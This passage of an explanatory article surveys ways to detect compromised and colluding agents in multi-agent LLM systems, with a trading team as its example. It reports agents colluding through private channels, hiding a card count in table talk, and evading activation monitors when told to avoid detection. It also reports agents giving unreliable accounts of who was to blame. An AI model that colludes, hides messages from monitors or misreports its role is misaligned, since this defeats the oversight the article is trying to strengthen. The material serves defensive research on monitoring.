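The owner may also need those records if regulators investigate. Antitrust enforcement has traditionally looked for communication or intent, and agents that learn from prices may leave evidence of neither. But Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

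## Finding the compromised component

An operator who suspects that one component is compromised has two jobs. The first is to detect the problem while the system is running, early enough to stop a bad decision. Some false alarms are acceptable if each causes only a short delay. The second is to work out, after a bad decision, which agent caused it and at which step. This can take longer, but a mistake is more serious because repairing the wrong agent leaves the fault in place.

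### Looking for an outlier in the network

Many detectors for running systems treat the team as a network, with agents as nodes and messages as the links between them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built a detector that checks the team after every round of discussion:

1. A text-embedding model turns each agent's messages into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
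2. The same model does this for the messages that passed along each link.
3. A graph neural network, which is a program that learns from networks, adjusts each agent's numbers using those of the agents that sent it messages.
4. A classifier turns the result into a probability that the agent is under attack.
5. The system cuts the outgoing links of high-risk agents, so the others stop receiving their messages.

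G-Safeguard is a detector trained on conversations in which the attackers are labelled. Wang and colleagues generated these conversations with teams of GPT-4o-mini agents, then used the detector on other models and larger teams without retraining it. Trained on teams of eight, it cut the share of misbehaving agents in a team of 65 from 51 to 12 per cent after three rounds.

G-Safeguard also reportedly recognised attackers with more than 80 per cent accuracy in teams whose members had different roles. Accuracy is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. If two of eight agents are attackers, a detector that never raises an alarm is 75 per cent accurate. When Claude 3.5 Haiku agents faced attacks through their tools, more of them misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes.

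Operators rarely have a collection of labelled attacks. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore trained a detector on normal conversations only. It describes each agent by its own answer, the average of its neighbours' answers and the average of the whole team's. During training, the program adds random noise to some agents' numbers to create artificial outliers. It learns to place the sound agents close together and the artificial outliers far away. In use, it scores each agent like this:

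suspicion = −(average similarity between this agent and all the agents in the team)

The three agents with the highest scores lose their links to the rest.

### Attacks the detector has not seen

Miao and colleagues compared the two detectors on attacks that planted false information in agents' memories. They tested G-Safeguard twice, once after training it on labelled attacks of this kind and once after training it only on attacks through the agents' prompts. The table gives the AUROC.

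| Network shape | G-Safeguard, familiar attack | G-Safeguard, unfamiliar attack | BlindGuard, unfamiliar attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Tree | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Star | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

G-Safeguard was excellent at detecting the attack it was trained on but not much better than chance on the other. BlindGuard did better on the unfamiliar attack, but with an AUROC of 0.76, it still ranks a sound agent as more suspicious than an attacker about a quarter of the time. In the main tests, its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.94 for attacks through tools, but between 0.60 and 0.76 for prompt attacks on mathematics problems. BlindGuard's performance barely changed when attackers made a simple attempt to adapt to it.

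Each of these teams contained three attackers, and BlindGuard always flagged three agents. In a team with no attackers, it would wrongly flag three agents every time. Miao and colleagues also tried a version that flags any agent that scores above a fixed threshold, which an operator could use without knowing the number of attackers. It limited some attacks about as well as the original and others less well, but they don't report how often it wrongly flagged agents.

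Newer detectors keep the network approach but change what they look for. *INFA-Guard* (2026) accounts for agents that attackers have infected, and *SAIGuard* (2026) simulates the state of the team's communication so that it can intervene earlier. But *CatchBench* (2026) points out that G-Safeguard and several similar detectors have been tested mainly on attacks, not on ordinary faults such as out-of-date data. An analyst agent that reads yesterday's prices by mistake may write a normal report, so checking the data's timestamp would catch that fault more reliably than searching for unusual messages.

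### Comparing internal states with normal work

An attacker can make a false report read like a sound one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, therefore propose a detector, AcMAS, that reads a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text. The method has four steps:

1. Run the team on harmless tasks and save the activations from the model's final layer at the end of each answer.
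2. Scale each set of activations to the same length and average them, which gives a prototype of normal work.
3. During operation, calculate each agent's distance from the prototype as 1 minus the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
4. Flag the agent if the distance is above a threshold, normally 0.12.

An agent with a similarity of 0.95 has a distance of 0.05 and passes, while one with a similarity of 0.80 has a distance of 0.20 and is flagged. The prototype can be built from harmless runs alone, but Xu and colleagues used labelled examples of attacked agents to choose the threshold. The best thresholds for their five attack scenarios were all between 0.10 and 0.14, which suggests that one setting can cover several kinds of attack. The evidence is weaker for new kinds of attack, because all five scenarios were used to choose the threshold.

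The tests also included the older detectors and measured the false-alarm rates missing from the earlier studies. In half the tests, all the agents spoke in fixed rounds, while in the others each agent had its own job and acted when its task was ready. The table shows averages across the five scenarios.

| Detector | Recall, fixed rounds | False alarms, fixed rounds | Recall, separate jobs | False alarms, separate jobs |
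|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 80% | 23% | 51% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | 61% | 33% | 39% | 55% |
| AcMAS | 94% | 5% | 93% | 6% |

When the agents had separate jobs, G-Safeguard performed close to chance, and BlindGuard flagged a larger share of the sound agents than of the compromised ones. A trading pipeline is more like this setup than the one with fixed rounds, because the trader and the risk manager have different jobs and wait for earlier results. The comparison may favour AcMAS, since the designers of AcMAS ran the tests and chose attacks that were hard to spot in text. The older detectors' results also varied by about 30 percentage points between runs.

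Even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per agent could be a nuisance. If a team has eight sound agents and the detector's errors are independent, 34 per cent of checks will produce at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁸). An operator who ran the check daily and stopped trading for the day after every alarm would lose about a third of all trading days.

The detector also needs a prototype built from normal work on the task at hand. When Xu and colleagues built a prototype from general-knowledge questions and then gave the agents tasks that involved tools, AcMAS flagged every sound agent. Adding 100 harmless runs of the new task to the 100 old ones made no difference. With 200 new runs the false-alarm rate fell to 16 per cent, and with 300 it fell to 7 per cent. They say that building a new prototype takes only 50 to 100 runs, so it is better than adding to the old one. A trading team would probably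 need a new prototype whenever its model or task changed, and a market crash might have the same effect as a new task.

AcMAS works only if the operator can read the model's activations, which rules out most models rented through an online service. Attackers who change an agent's behaviour gradually are also an unsolved problem.

AcMAS pushes a flagged agent's activations back towards the prototype and has it answer again, instead of removing it. On school mathematics problems, the team was right 82.8 per cent of the time without an attack and 9.0 per cent with one. Cutting off the agents that G-Safeguard flagged raised accuracy to 63.9 per cent, and AcMAS raised it to 81.3 per cent. But a model can solve those problems without outside information. If a trading analyst agent has read a false earnings report, adjusting its activations cannot supply the true figure.

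### When the sound agent is the outlier

A detector that compares agents with one another relies on the majority being sound. Suppose a false story misleads three of four analysts. Their reports have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to the fourth analyst's report. Leaving out each agent's comparison with itself, BlindGuard's formula gives each misled analyst an average similarity of 0.7, or (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3. The average for the sound analyst is 0.3, so that analyst looks the most suspicious. If the system cuts it off, the remaining three agree with each other and the team appears healthy.

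The bull and the bear could set off such a detector even on a normal day. Comparing each agent with its own past work would avoid some of these false alarms.

AcMAS depends less on the majority because its prototype starts from earlier harmless runs, and Xu and colleagues found that it still worked well when half the agents were compromised. But an uncompromised agent that notices something rare, such as signs of fraud in a company's accounts, may also have unusual activations. So might an agent that refuses an instruction to collude.

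None of these studies reports how often its detector flags an uncompromised agent that is right when the others are wrong. A tester can measure this by giving one agent true evidence that the rest lack and counting how often the detector flags it. Until testers do this, an alarm is a good reason to delay a trade and check the agent's sources, but not to ignore what the agent said.

### Replaying a bad decision

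After a bad decision, the investigator can test each suspect by replacing its output:

1. Restore the system to its saved state just before the suspect's output, including the portfolio's holdings.
2. Substitute a sound output, for example one that a clean copy of the agent writes from verified sources.
3. Rerun all the later steps and record the decision.
4. Repeat this several times, and also rerun the system with the original output, to allow for chance variation.

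*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction turns failure into success, and the root cause as the earliest such error.

In this invented example, the news analyst read a false story about fraud, and the trading system sold shares that it should have held.

| Output replaced | Reruns that ended in SELL |
|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 |
| News analyst's report | 3 of 20 |
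| Technical analyst's report | 17 of 20 |
| Bear's argument | 7 of 20 |
| Trader's proposal | 2 of 20 |

Replacing the technical report made no real difference, but replacing any of the other three outputs usually prevented the sale. The news report was the earliest of those three, so it is the root cause. An investigator who looked only for the largest effect would have blamed the trader, which had only passed on the false story.

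A detector can make the same mistake while the system is running. Xu and colleagues note that messages from a compromised agent also change the activations of the agents that receive them. G-Safeguard deliberately looks for infected agents as well as the original attacker. This helps contain an attack, since an agent that repeats a false report can mislead others, but it doesn't tell the operator what to repair.

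To find out whether an agent caused the error or only passed it on, the investigator can give it verified input and leave its current instructions and memory unchanged. If the trader now proposes HOLD, it was reacting sensibly to a false report. If it still proposes SELL, its instructions or memory may be corrupt. The investigator should then test the news analyst the same way. If it writes a sound report from verified articles, the problem is in the news feed.

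Replay depends on a complete and accurate record of what each agent received and sent, so an investigator working from a falsified log can blame the wrong agent. The investigator also has to know that the decision was bad. A sale that lost money may have been reasonable given the evidence available that day. A better sign of failure is that the system repeatedly makes a different decision from the original when all its inputs are sound.

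### When either of two agents could have caused the error

Replacing one output at a time can miss the cause. Suppose the news analyst and the social media analyst both report the false fraud story. Replacing either report alone will stop the sale if the trader needs both reports to sell, but not if one is enough. In the second case, neither report will appear to be the cause.

| News report | Social media report | Decision if one false report is enough | Decision if it takes both |
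|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | SELL | SELL |
| Sound | False | SELL | HOLD |
| False | Sound | SELL | HOLD |
| Sound | Sound | HOLD | HOLD |

If both analysts file false reports and either report is enough to cause the sale, correcting only one doesn't change the decision, so both analysts appear innocent. Replacing the trader's proposal with HOLD does change the decision, so the earliest-decisive-error rule would blame the trader, even though it isn't compromised.

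The investigator can find both causes by working in the opposite direction, starting from a run in which every output is sound and putting back one original output at a time. Either false report then causes a sale by itself. This test misses cases where it takes both reports to cause a sale, but correcting either one in the original run catches them, because it prevents the sale. Running both tests covers both cases and, for a team of eight, takes only 16 replacements, not counting repeats. Testing every pair as well would add 28 in each direction, which may be worthwhile if the single replacements don't explain the decision.

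The choice of definition also affects which agents are blamed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) places the failure at the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. If several agents send false reports and any one report is enough to cause the failure, this definition blames only the agent whose report arrived first. An operator who repaired only that agent would still have the same problem. *ASCon* (2026) avoids this by allowing several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, also notes that the usual format of one agent and one step can be extended to failures with several interacting causes.

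### Finding the error from the log

Replaying every step of a long run is expensive. Researchers have therefore developed programs that read the log of a failed run and name the agent and step responsible, a task called failure attribution. A common benchmark is Who&When, from the 2025 paper *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two usual scores. Agent accuracy is the share of failures in which the program identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step. If the bear agent made its mistake at step 6 and the program picks the bear's second argument at step 8, the answer is right about the agent but wrong about the step.

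Agent accuracy is easier to achieve than step accuracy. In a run where four agents each speak ten times, a random guess finds the right agent 25 per cent of the time and the right step 2.5 per cent of the time. A program with 50 per cent agent accuracy therefore does better than chance, but an operator who removed the agents it named would be wrong half the time. An investigator may need only the agent's name to decide what to isolate first, but needs the step to work out which source misled the agent and which later decisions to check.

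Many of these programs ask a language model to read the whole log. According to *DCFA* (2026), methods that rely on the model's own reasoning get worse as logs get longer, which is a problem for a trading loop that runs every day. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores the steps without having a language model write an explanation. It reports better step accuracy on Who&When than methods based on language models, and 79 per cent less computing time than the fastest of them. The score depends partly on a step's position in the log, so the method may do less well in a system where errors tend to occur at different points.

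Small test sets also make the methods hard to rank. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses 184 failed runs from two agent systems, each with one labelled step. A method that was right on half of them would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a lead of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance. One label per run also can't represent a failure with two separate causes.

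Those runs came from agents that failed at their tasks rather than attackers trying to sound convincing. In Ju and colleagues' debates, for example, a monitoring model rarely found the persuasive insider. It therefore makes sense to use log readers to choose which steps to replay first. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps in one failed run can pass the replay test, so an investigator should not stop at the first one.

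### Asking the agents who was responsible

It would be much easier to ask the agents what went wrong. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely agents' judgements of responsibility matched their behaviour. The study paired 800 agents, all built on Llama-3.3-70B, in a game with nine locations. Locations farther out offered larger rewards but carried a higher risk of capture by a predator. Each agent chose a location and the pair went to the midpoint, so the choices showed which agent had moved the pair towards danger. After each round, each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

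The agents' answers contained some information, since agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. But this relationship was weaker after a capture (a slope of 0.036) than after a success (0.049). In people who played the same game, it was stronger after a capture (0.066, compared with 0.042 after a success). The agents' accounts were therefore less informative after a failure, which is when an investigator would want them.

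It was also hard to tell from the agents' answers how they treated their partners. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests were less inclined to claim credit and avoid blame (a correlation of −0.25). Among the agents the correlation was −0.15, and it almost disappeared (−0.04) after Okada and colleagues accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. They warn against relying on such answers for oversight.

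The study covers one older model, and none of its agents was compromised. The agents also had to judge shared responsibility, which is harder than saying which article they had read. But a compromised agent may be even less reliable, since it could have instructions to blame someone else, and an uncompromised agent that believed a false report may sincerely defend it. An investigator can still ask each agent for its sources, check them against the stored inputs, and replay the step.

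## Detecting collusion from messages and internal activations

Replaying outputs one at a time can miss collusion, so a monitor has to look for signs of coordination. It can read the agents' messages or examine the models' activations while the agents write.

### What a reader of messages can find

Reading agents' messages works well for detecting collusion when the agents discuss their plans where the monitor can see them. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested detectors on episodes from Shi and colleagues' experiment, in which pairs of agents approved each other's work without the required log. A simple classifier that counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89 because these agents had discussed the collusion openly.

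The agents' justifications and reflections contain much less evidence of collusion. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues repeated the experiment and recorded 229 collusive episodes. A language-model judge found collusion stated in the justifications or reflections in only two of them. This is compatible with the classifier's result, because the classifier's evidence came from the messages the pairs sent each other.

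Agents can also hide information in text that looks ordinary. Rose and colleagues tested judges on a blackjack game in which one player secretly told a partner about the card count during table talk. They ran 20 games with collusion and 20 without.

| Judge | What it knew in advance | Collusive games flagged | Harmless games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Nothing about card counting | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
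| Claude Sonnet 5 | Nothing about card counting | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | That players might be counting cards together | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion in this game | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion on committees | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Claude made no mistakes when given examples of the same kind of collusion, but an operator rarely has such examples in advance. When the examples came from a different setting, it missed almost half the cases.

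### From activations to one score for the group

A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations. AcMAS measures how far an agent is from normal work, whereas a probe learns from labelled examples of both collusion and honest work. Rose and colleagues train theirs in four steps:

1. Run groups in which some agents have secret instructions to collude, and save each agent's activations from the middle layers of the model at the end of its public messages.
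2. Rescale each value so that it has an average of 0 and a typical spread of 1.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate colluders from honest agents.
4. Score a new agent by multiplying each of its rescaled values by the matching weight and adding up the results.

Suppose a model had only two activation values and the weights were 0.6 and 0.8. An agent with values 2 and 1 would score 2.0 (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1), and one with values −0.5 and 0.25 would score −0.1. Real models have thousands of values in each layer.

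The monitor then needs a single score for the group, and Rose and colleagues compare five ways to calculate it. Peak Suspicion takes the highest agent score. Deception Split subtracts the average of the other scores from the average of the two highest. These two invented groups have the same peak but different splits.

| Agents' scores | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.6, 0.2, −0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
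| 2.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The split is larger when two agents stand out together, but this version assumes exactly two colluders. The Asymmetry Probe feeds the split, average, range and variance of the scores into another classifier. Sorted Concatenation sorts the agents by suspicion and trains a classifier on all their activations at once. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the scores.

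Rose and colleagues argue that no method is likely to be best in every case, because the right choice depends on how many agents collude and how much each one stands out.

### Near-perfect scores, and weaker ones on unfamiliar tasks

NARCBench, the test set that Rose and colleagues built, has three parts. Core contains 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine, finance and hiring. Four agents discuss two options for three rounds and then vote. In the collusion runs, two of the agents first agree in a private channel to push the worse option. Transfer contains six other kinds of task, including code review, news reporting and stock recommendations. Stego is the blackjack game.

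Rose and colleagues trained their probes only on Core and used them unchanged on the other two parts. For the Core results, they tested each field with a probe trained on the other 16. The table gives the AUROC, with ranges from the worst of the five methods to the best.

| Model | Core, best method | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
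| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The best method reached at least 0.99 on Stego with every model, but it wasn't always the same method. With GPT-OSS-20B, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 and the next best method only 0.77. With Qwen3-32B on Transfer, Activation Alignment was no better than chance. An operator has to choose a method in advance, so the top of each range overstates the performance they should expect.

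One Transfer task resembles the trading pipeline. Two of four stock analysts secretly want a committee to buy a certain share, so one praises it and the other criticizes the alternatives. With Qwen3-32B, the four methods that use the probe scored between 0.83 and 0.99. But agents refused to collude in two of the six collusion runs, so these scores are based on four cases of collusion. The honest analysts often repeated the colluders' arguments in their reports, which would make it harder for a reader to tell who had made them first.

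Methods with a high AUROC also had poor recall. With Llama-3.1-70B, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 on Transfer but caught only 38 per cent of collusion runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. When Mohsin and Rahman pooled the six kinds of task, the best methods caught 17 to 23 per cent. They point out that with at most 36 harmless runs, a 1 per cent rate means no false alarms at all. Even then, the true rate could be as high as 8 per cent, because a detector with that rate would raise no alarms in 36 harmless runs about 5 per cent of the time (0.92³⁶).

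In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) reran the probes on four models, including two that Rose and colleagues had not used. The average AUROC was 0.993 on Core and 0.729 on Transfer. This confirms the overall pattern, but both studies used the same transcripts, so any flaw in NARCBench's design would affect both.

Larger groups were harder to monitor. When Rose and colleagues put two colluders in a group of eight Qwen3-32B agents, the AUROC on Transfer was between 0.45 and 0.64.

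### Agents that refuse to collude

In NARCBench, every colluder has an instruction to collude and no honest agent has one. The instruction stays in the agent's context while it writes, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decides to do.

Rose and colleagues tried to rule out such shortcuts by varying the wording of the scenarios. They also trained another probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But neither half had the instruction, so this check can't show whether the main probe responds to the instruction.

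Mohsin and Rahman tested this directly by adding refusers, agents that are instructed to collude but decline. They reused the 50 Core scenarios with groups of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents. Each group talked for four rounds before voting, and between one agent and all but one received the instruction to collude. The researchers ran 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 harmless discussions.

| Harmless discussion | Runs | What happens in it |
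|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 | Nobody has an extra instruction |
| Honest private talk | 600 | Some agents have an extra instruction with an honest purpose, and may use a private channel |
| Refusers | 300 | Some agents have the instruction to collude, and refuse |
| Open preference | 150 | Some agents have a preference for the target that they may openly disclose |
| Cost pressure | 150 | The chair announces that budget and deadlines favour the target |

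A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method did about as well as chance at telling colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt the detection step of AcMAS, whose code was not public, and tallied which agents it flagged.

| Agents | Flagged by the rebuilt AcMAS |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Refusers | 85% |
| Agents in honest private talk | 76% |
| Ordinary agents | 19% |

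Xu and colleagues reported false-alarm rates of 5 to 6 per cent for AcMAS, so the rebuilt version may not perform like the original. But general oversensitivity would not explain why it flagged agents that had refused over four times as often as ordinary agents. An operator who cut off every flagged agent would lose the ones that had refused, which could provide useful evidence.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a new probe whose honest examples included refusers and the other harmless groups. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But each refuser's prompt included a note that it had decided not to take part, so the probe could have been detecting the note. When they removed the instructions, the notes and the private messages from the context and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61.

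The AUROC fell less in the other tests. Without the instructions, it was 0.75 for a code-review task, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B agents and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. Removing text also makes the probe's inputs unlike those it was trained on, which may explain part of the fall.

Another comparison avoids this problem without changing the context. In some runs, the agents with the instruction made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The probe flagged 59 per cent of these runs, compared with 90 per cent of the runs in which agents acted on the instruction. It therefore responded partly to what the agents did, but it could also flag agents that had not acted on the instruction.

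Mohsin and Rahman also tried a classifier that used only the length and number of messages, the speaking order and the group size. Its AUROC was 0.88 for separating colluders from ordinary agents, but only 0.54 for separating colluders from refusers. A test that compares colluders only with ordinary agents is therefore very easy for a monitor to pass.

J-PACT, a detector by Molinari and Bettineschi, needs no labelled examples. It translates activations into words the model is inclined to use, and looks for concepts that two agents share more with each other than with the other agents. J-PACT reached an AUROC of 0.921 on Core but only 0.519 on Transfer, where honest agents with related roles also share concepts. In a group of four, it can divide the agents into two pairs but cannot tell which pair colluded. Molinari and Bettineschi did not test it on refusers, and two agents that both refused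 the same instruction might share the same concepts.

### Scoring the discussion after the vote

A monitor can also score well because it has access to the result of the vote. Mohsin and Rahman count an attempt as successful if every colluder votes for the target. If a test includes only successful attempts and scores them after the vote, the monitor can flag any group in which someone voted for the target. That rule had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but caught nothing before it. Two language-model judges scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

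Counting only successes leaves out many cases an operator would want to catch. Of the 1,000 attempts, 588 failed, and the same agents might succeed next time.

Mohsin and Rahman report that NARCBench's Core results come from scoring after the vote. Rose and colleagues' own account is less clear, because they describe taking the activations from the three rounds of discussion in one place and from the final vote in another. They kept only the collusion runs in which both colluders voted for the target and showed some sign of coordinating, which left 36 of 50.

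In a trading team, placing an order corresponds to casting a vote. A monitor that raises an alarm after seeing the order may be reacting to the trade itself, and the alarm comes too late to stop the trade.

### When nobody argues for the target in public

Before the vote, the retrained probe caught 86 per cent of all collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Language-model judges and text classifiers that read the public messages caught 10 to 25 per cent. This looks like strong evidence that activations reveal collusion better than text does.

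But the two kinds of monitor had different information. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so a monitor reading the messages had little to find. The probe used activations that reflected the secret instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman labelled the position each agent took in every round and trained a classifier on those labels to estimate how much any reader could have found. This classifier caught 5 per cent of attempts. Their text classifier caught 20 per cent and one of the judges caught 25 per cent, so the wording of the messages evidently contains evidence that the labels leave out. They treat the 5 per cent figure as a ceiling for monitors that read public messages, but it is better understood as an estimate for a monitor that knows only which option each agent supports.

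Detectors that read messages have more evidence when collusion changes a decision, because 81 per cent of successful attempts included a public argument for the target.

The probe's sensitivity to instructions can still be useful. If an attacker slips an instruction to collude into part of an agent's input that nobody checks, the probe could provide the first warning. An operator who can read every agent's instructions doesn't need a probe to find such an instruction.

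### Detecting a decision or a trained goal

Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether a probe can detect more than the instruction to collude. They gave all the agents the same instruction and told them they could choose whether to take part. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to tell the two groups apart could not rely on the instruction, because both had received it.

On new scenarios, this decision probe separated the clearest joiners from the refusers with an AUROC of 0.98. In the main collusion runs, with the instructions removed from the context, it separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. The decision to collude therefore seems to leave some trace in the activations.

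The trace is too weak for a reliable alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the decision probe caught 19 per cent of attempts before the vote. Adding more harmless discussions to its training data raised this to 45 per cent, but adding more examples of agents that joined the collusion did not help. The worst false alarms came from honest agents that talked in private, so the probe may be detecting private agreement as much as an intention to deceive.

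In another experiment, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into the model's weights instead of giving it as an instruction. They trained one copy of the model on colluders' replies, leaving out the instructions that had produced them, and another on the replies of honest agents that had talked in private. They then gave both copies the same honest prompts in ten new scenarios. In a pilot, the copy trained on colluders' replies voted for the target 96 per cent of the time, and the other copy never did.

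The retrained probe separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, even though it had learned only from agents with written instructions. The decision probe reached 0.928. Both still did well on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target, with AUROCs of 0.991 and 0.891. This is the best evidence that a probe can detect a collusive goal when the agent has no written instruction, although the probes may have detected some other trace of the colluders' replies.

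The alarm thresholds did not carry over. At the threshold that had given a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in the main test, the retrained probe flagged every group with the collusive copy, but also 21 per cent of groups with the honest copy and 28 per cent of those with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but flagged only 14 per cent of the collusive groups.

Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether the model uses what the probe detects. When they erased the matching pattern from colluders' activations, the success rate of collusion fell from 41 to 26 per cent. Erasing a random pattern did not lower the rate.

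Molinari and Bettineschi provide a different kind of evidence, drawn from the blackjack game. The activations of the agent receiving the secret message reflected the correct count in 41 to 62 per cent of hands, depending on the count, compared with at most 10 per cent when the same agent had honest instructions. The count changed during the game, so the agent could not have got it from its original instructions.

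These experiments provide little evidence about collusion that agents develop by themselves. On the episodes from Shi and colleagues' experiment, where counting words had worked well, Mohsin and Rahman's probe had an AUROC of 0.50. In Rose and colleagues' version of that experiment, their methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73. If agents discuss such collusion openly, reading their messages is currently the better way to detect it.

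### Naming suspects without knowing how many there are

An operator usually doesn't know how many agents are colluding. Mohsin and Rahman deal with this by using a scan statistic, a method for finding an unusual subset in a larger set. It compares every possible group of suspects with the remaining agents:

S = (average score of the suspects − average score of the others) / √(1/number of suspects + 1/number of others)

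The denominator corrects for group size, because an average over very few agents varies more by chance. For a given number of suspects, the highest value always comes from the agents with the highest scores, so the program can sort the agents by score and check only one group of each size. With eight agents, it makes seven comparisons instead of 254.

In this invented example, five agents score 3.0, 2.6, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1.

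| Suspects | Their average | Average of the others | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.01 |
| Top 2 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 2.92 |
| Top 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.19 |
| Top 4 | 1.53 | −0.1 | 1.45 |

The value is highest for two suspects, so the scan flags the first two agents. It would flag at least one agent even in a harmless group, so the operator should act on the result only when S is above a threshold set on harmless runs.

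Using the retrained probe's scores, the scan identified the coalition's members almost perfectly before the vote. But the probe mostly detects which agents have received the instruction, so the scan was mostly finding those agents. The scan also caught fewer attempts than Peak Suspicion, 76 per cent compared with 86. An operator could use the highest score to decide whether to raise an alarm and the scan to decide which agents to investigate.

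### Keeping false alarms down over many checks

False alarms add up over many rounds, just as they do over many agents. Mohsin and Rahman avoid this by choosing a threshold that only 1 per cent of harmless discussions would cross at any point. With this threshold, their live alarm caught 93 per cent of attempts, usually in the round when the instruction arrived.

Rose and colleagues propose a way to accumulate evidence over many rounds, though they have not tested it at scale. The monitor starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it each round by a number that is large when the agents look suspicious. An alarm sounds if the total reaches 100. If the multiplier averages no more than 1 in harmless operation, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most 1 per cent. With multipliers of 4, 0.5, 10 and 6, the total becomes 4, 2, 20 and then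 120, so the alarm sounds in the fourth round.

Any such guarantee holds only if new harmless runs resemble the ones used to set the alarm threshold. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the retrained probe between committee discussions and code review, a threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms produced them in 2.5 and 4.0 per cent of harmless runs. Recall also fell from 87 to 71 per cent when agents knew their activations were monitored, and to 55 per cent when colluders were also told to avoid detection. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but the study did not test agents trained to beat the probe.

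### How many alarms are real

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, of which only 100 are collusive, and the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It also has the decision probe's recall of 45 per cent. It catches 45 collusive decisions and raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900. Only about 4 per cent of its alarms are real:

45 / (45 + 999) = 4.3%

If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, staff will spend 174 hours finding 45 cases, and the other 55 will go unnoticed. The table shows the same calculation for other recall figures from Mohsin and Rahman's tests.

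| Probe and false-alarm rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision probe, 1% | 45 | 999 | 4% |
| Decision probe, 0.1% | 24 | 100 | 19% |
| Retrained probe, 1% | 86 | 999 | 8% |
| Retrained probe, 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |

At 1 per cent, nearly doubling the recall raises the share of alarms that are real by only 4 percentage points. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps far more, though the monitor then misses more collusion. The retrained probe's figures also assume that the colluders have received an instruction the probe can detect.

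The operator's false alarm rate could be higher than 1 per cent because it depends on what harmless agents normally do. If analysts often check figures with each other in private, for example, the decision probe would probably raise more false alarms than it did in the test.

### A checklist for judging a collusion monitor

An assessor can apply the following checks to any collusion monitor, whether it uses messages or activations.

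| Check | How to apply it to a trading team | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the outcome | Record the monitor's score before the team places an order | The monitor was reacting to the trade |
| Count every attempt | Include runs in which the colluders failed to get the trade they wanted | It detects only collusion that succeeds |
| Include refusers | Add runs in which analysts receive the instruction to collude and turn it down | It detects the instruction |
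| Include honest private talk | Let analysts compare figures in a private channel | It detects private contact |
| Report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate | State how many attempts the monitor catches when it flags 1 per cent of harmless runs | A high AUROC is hiding an impractical alarm |
| Retest on new wording | Rewrite the instructions, and reset the threshold using harmless runs with wording the monitor has not seen | It has memorised phrases, or its threshold does not carry over |

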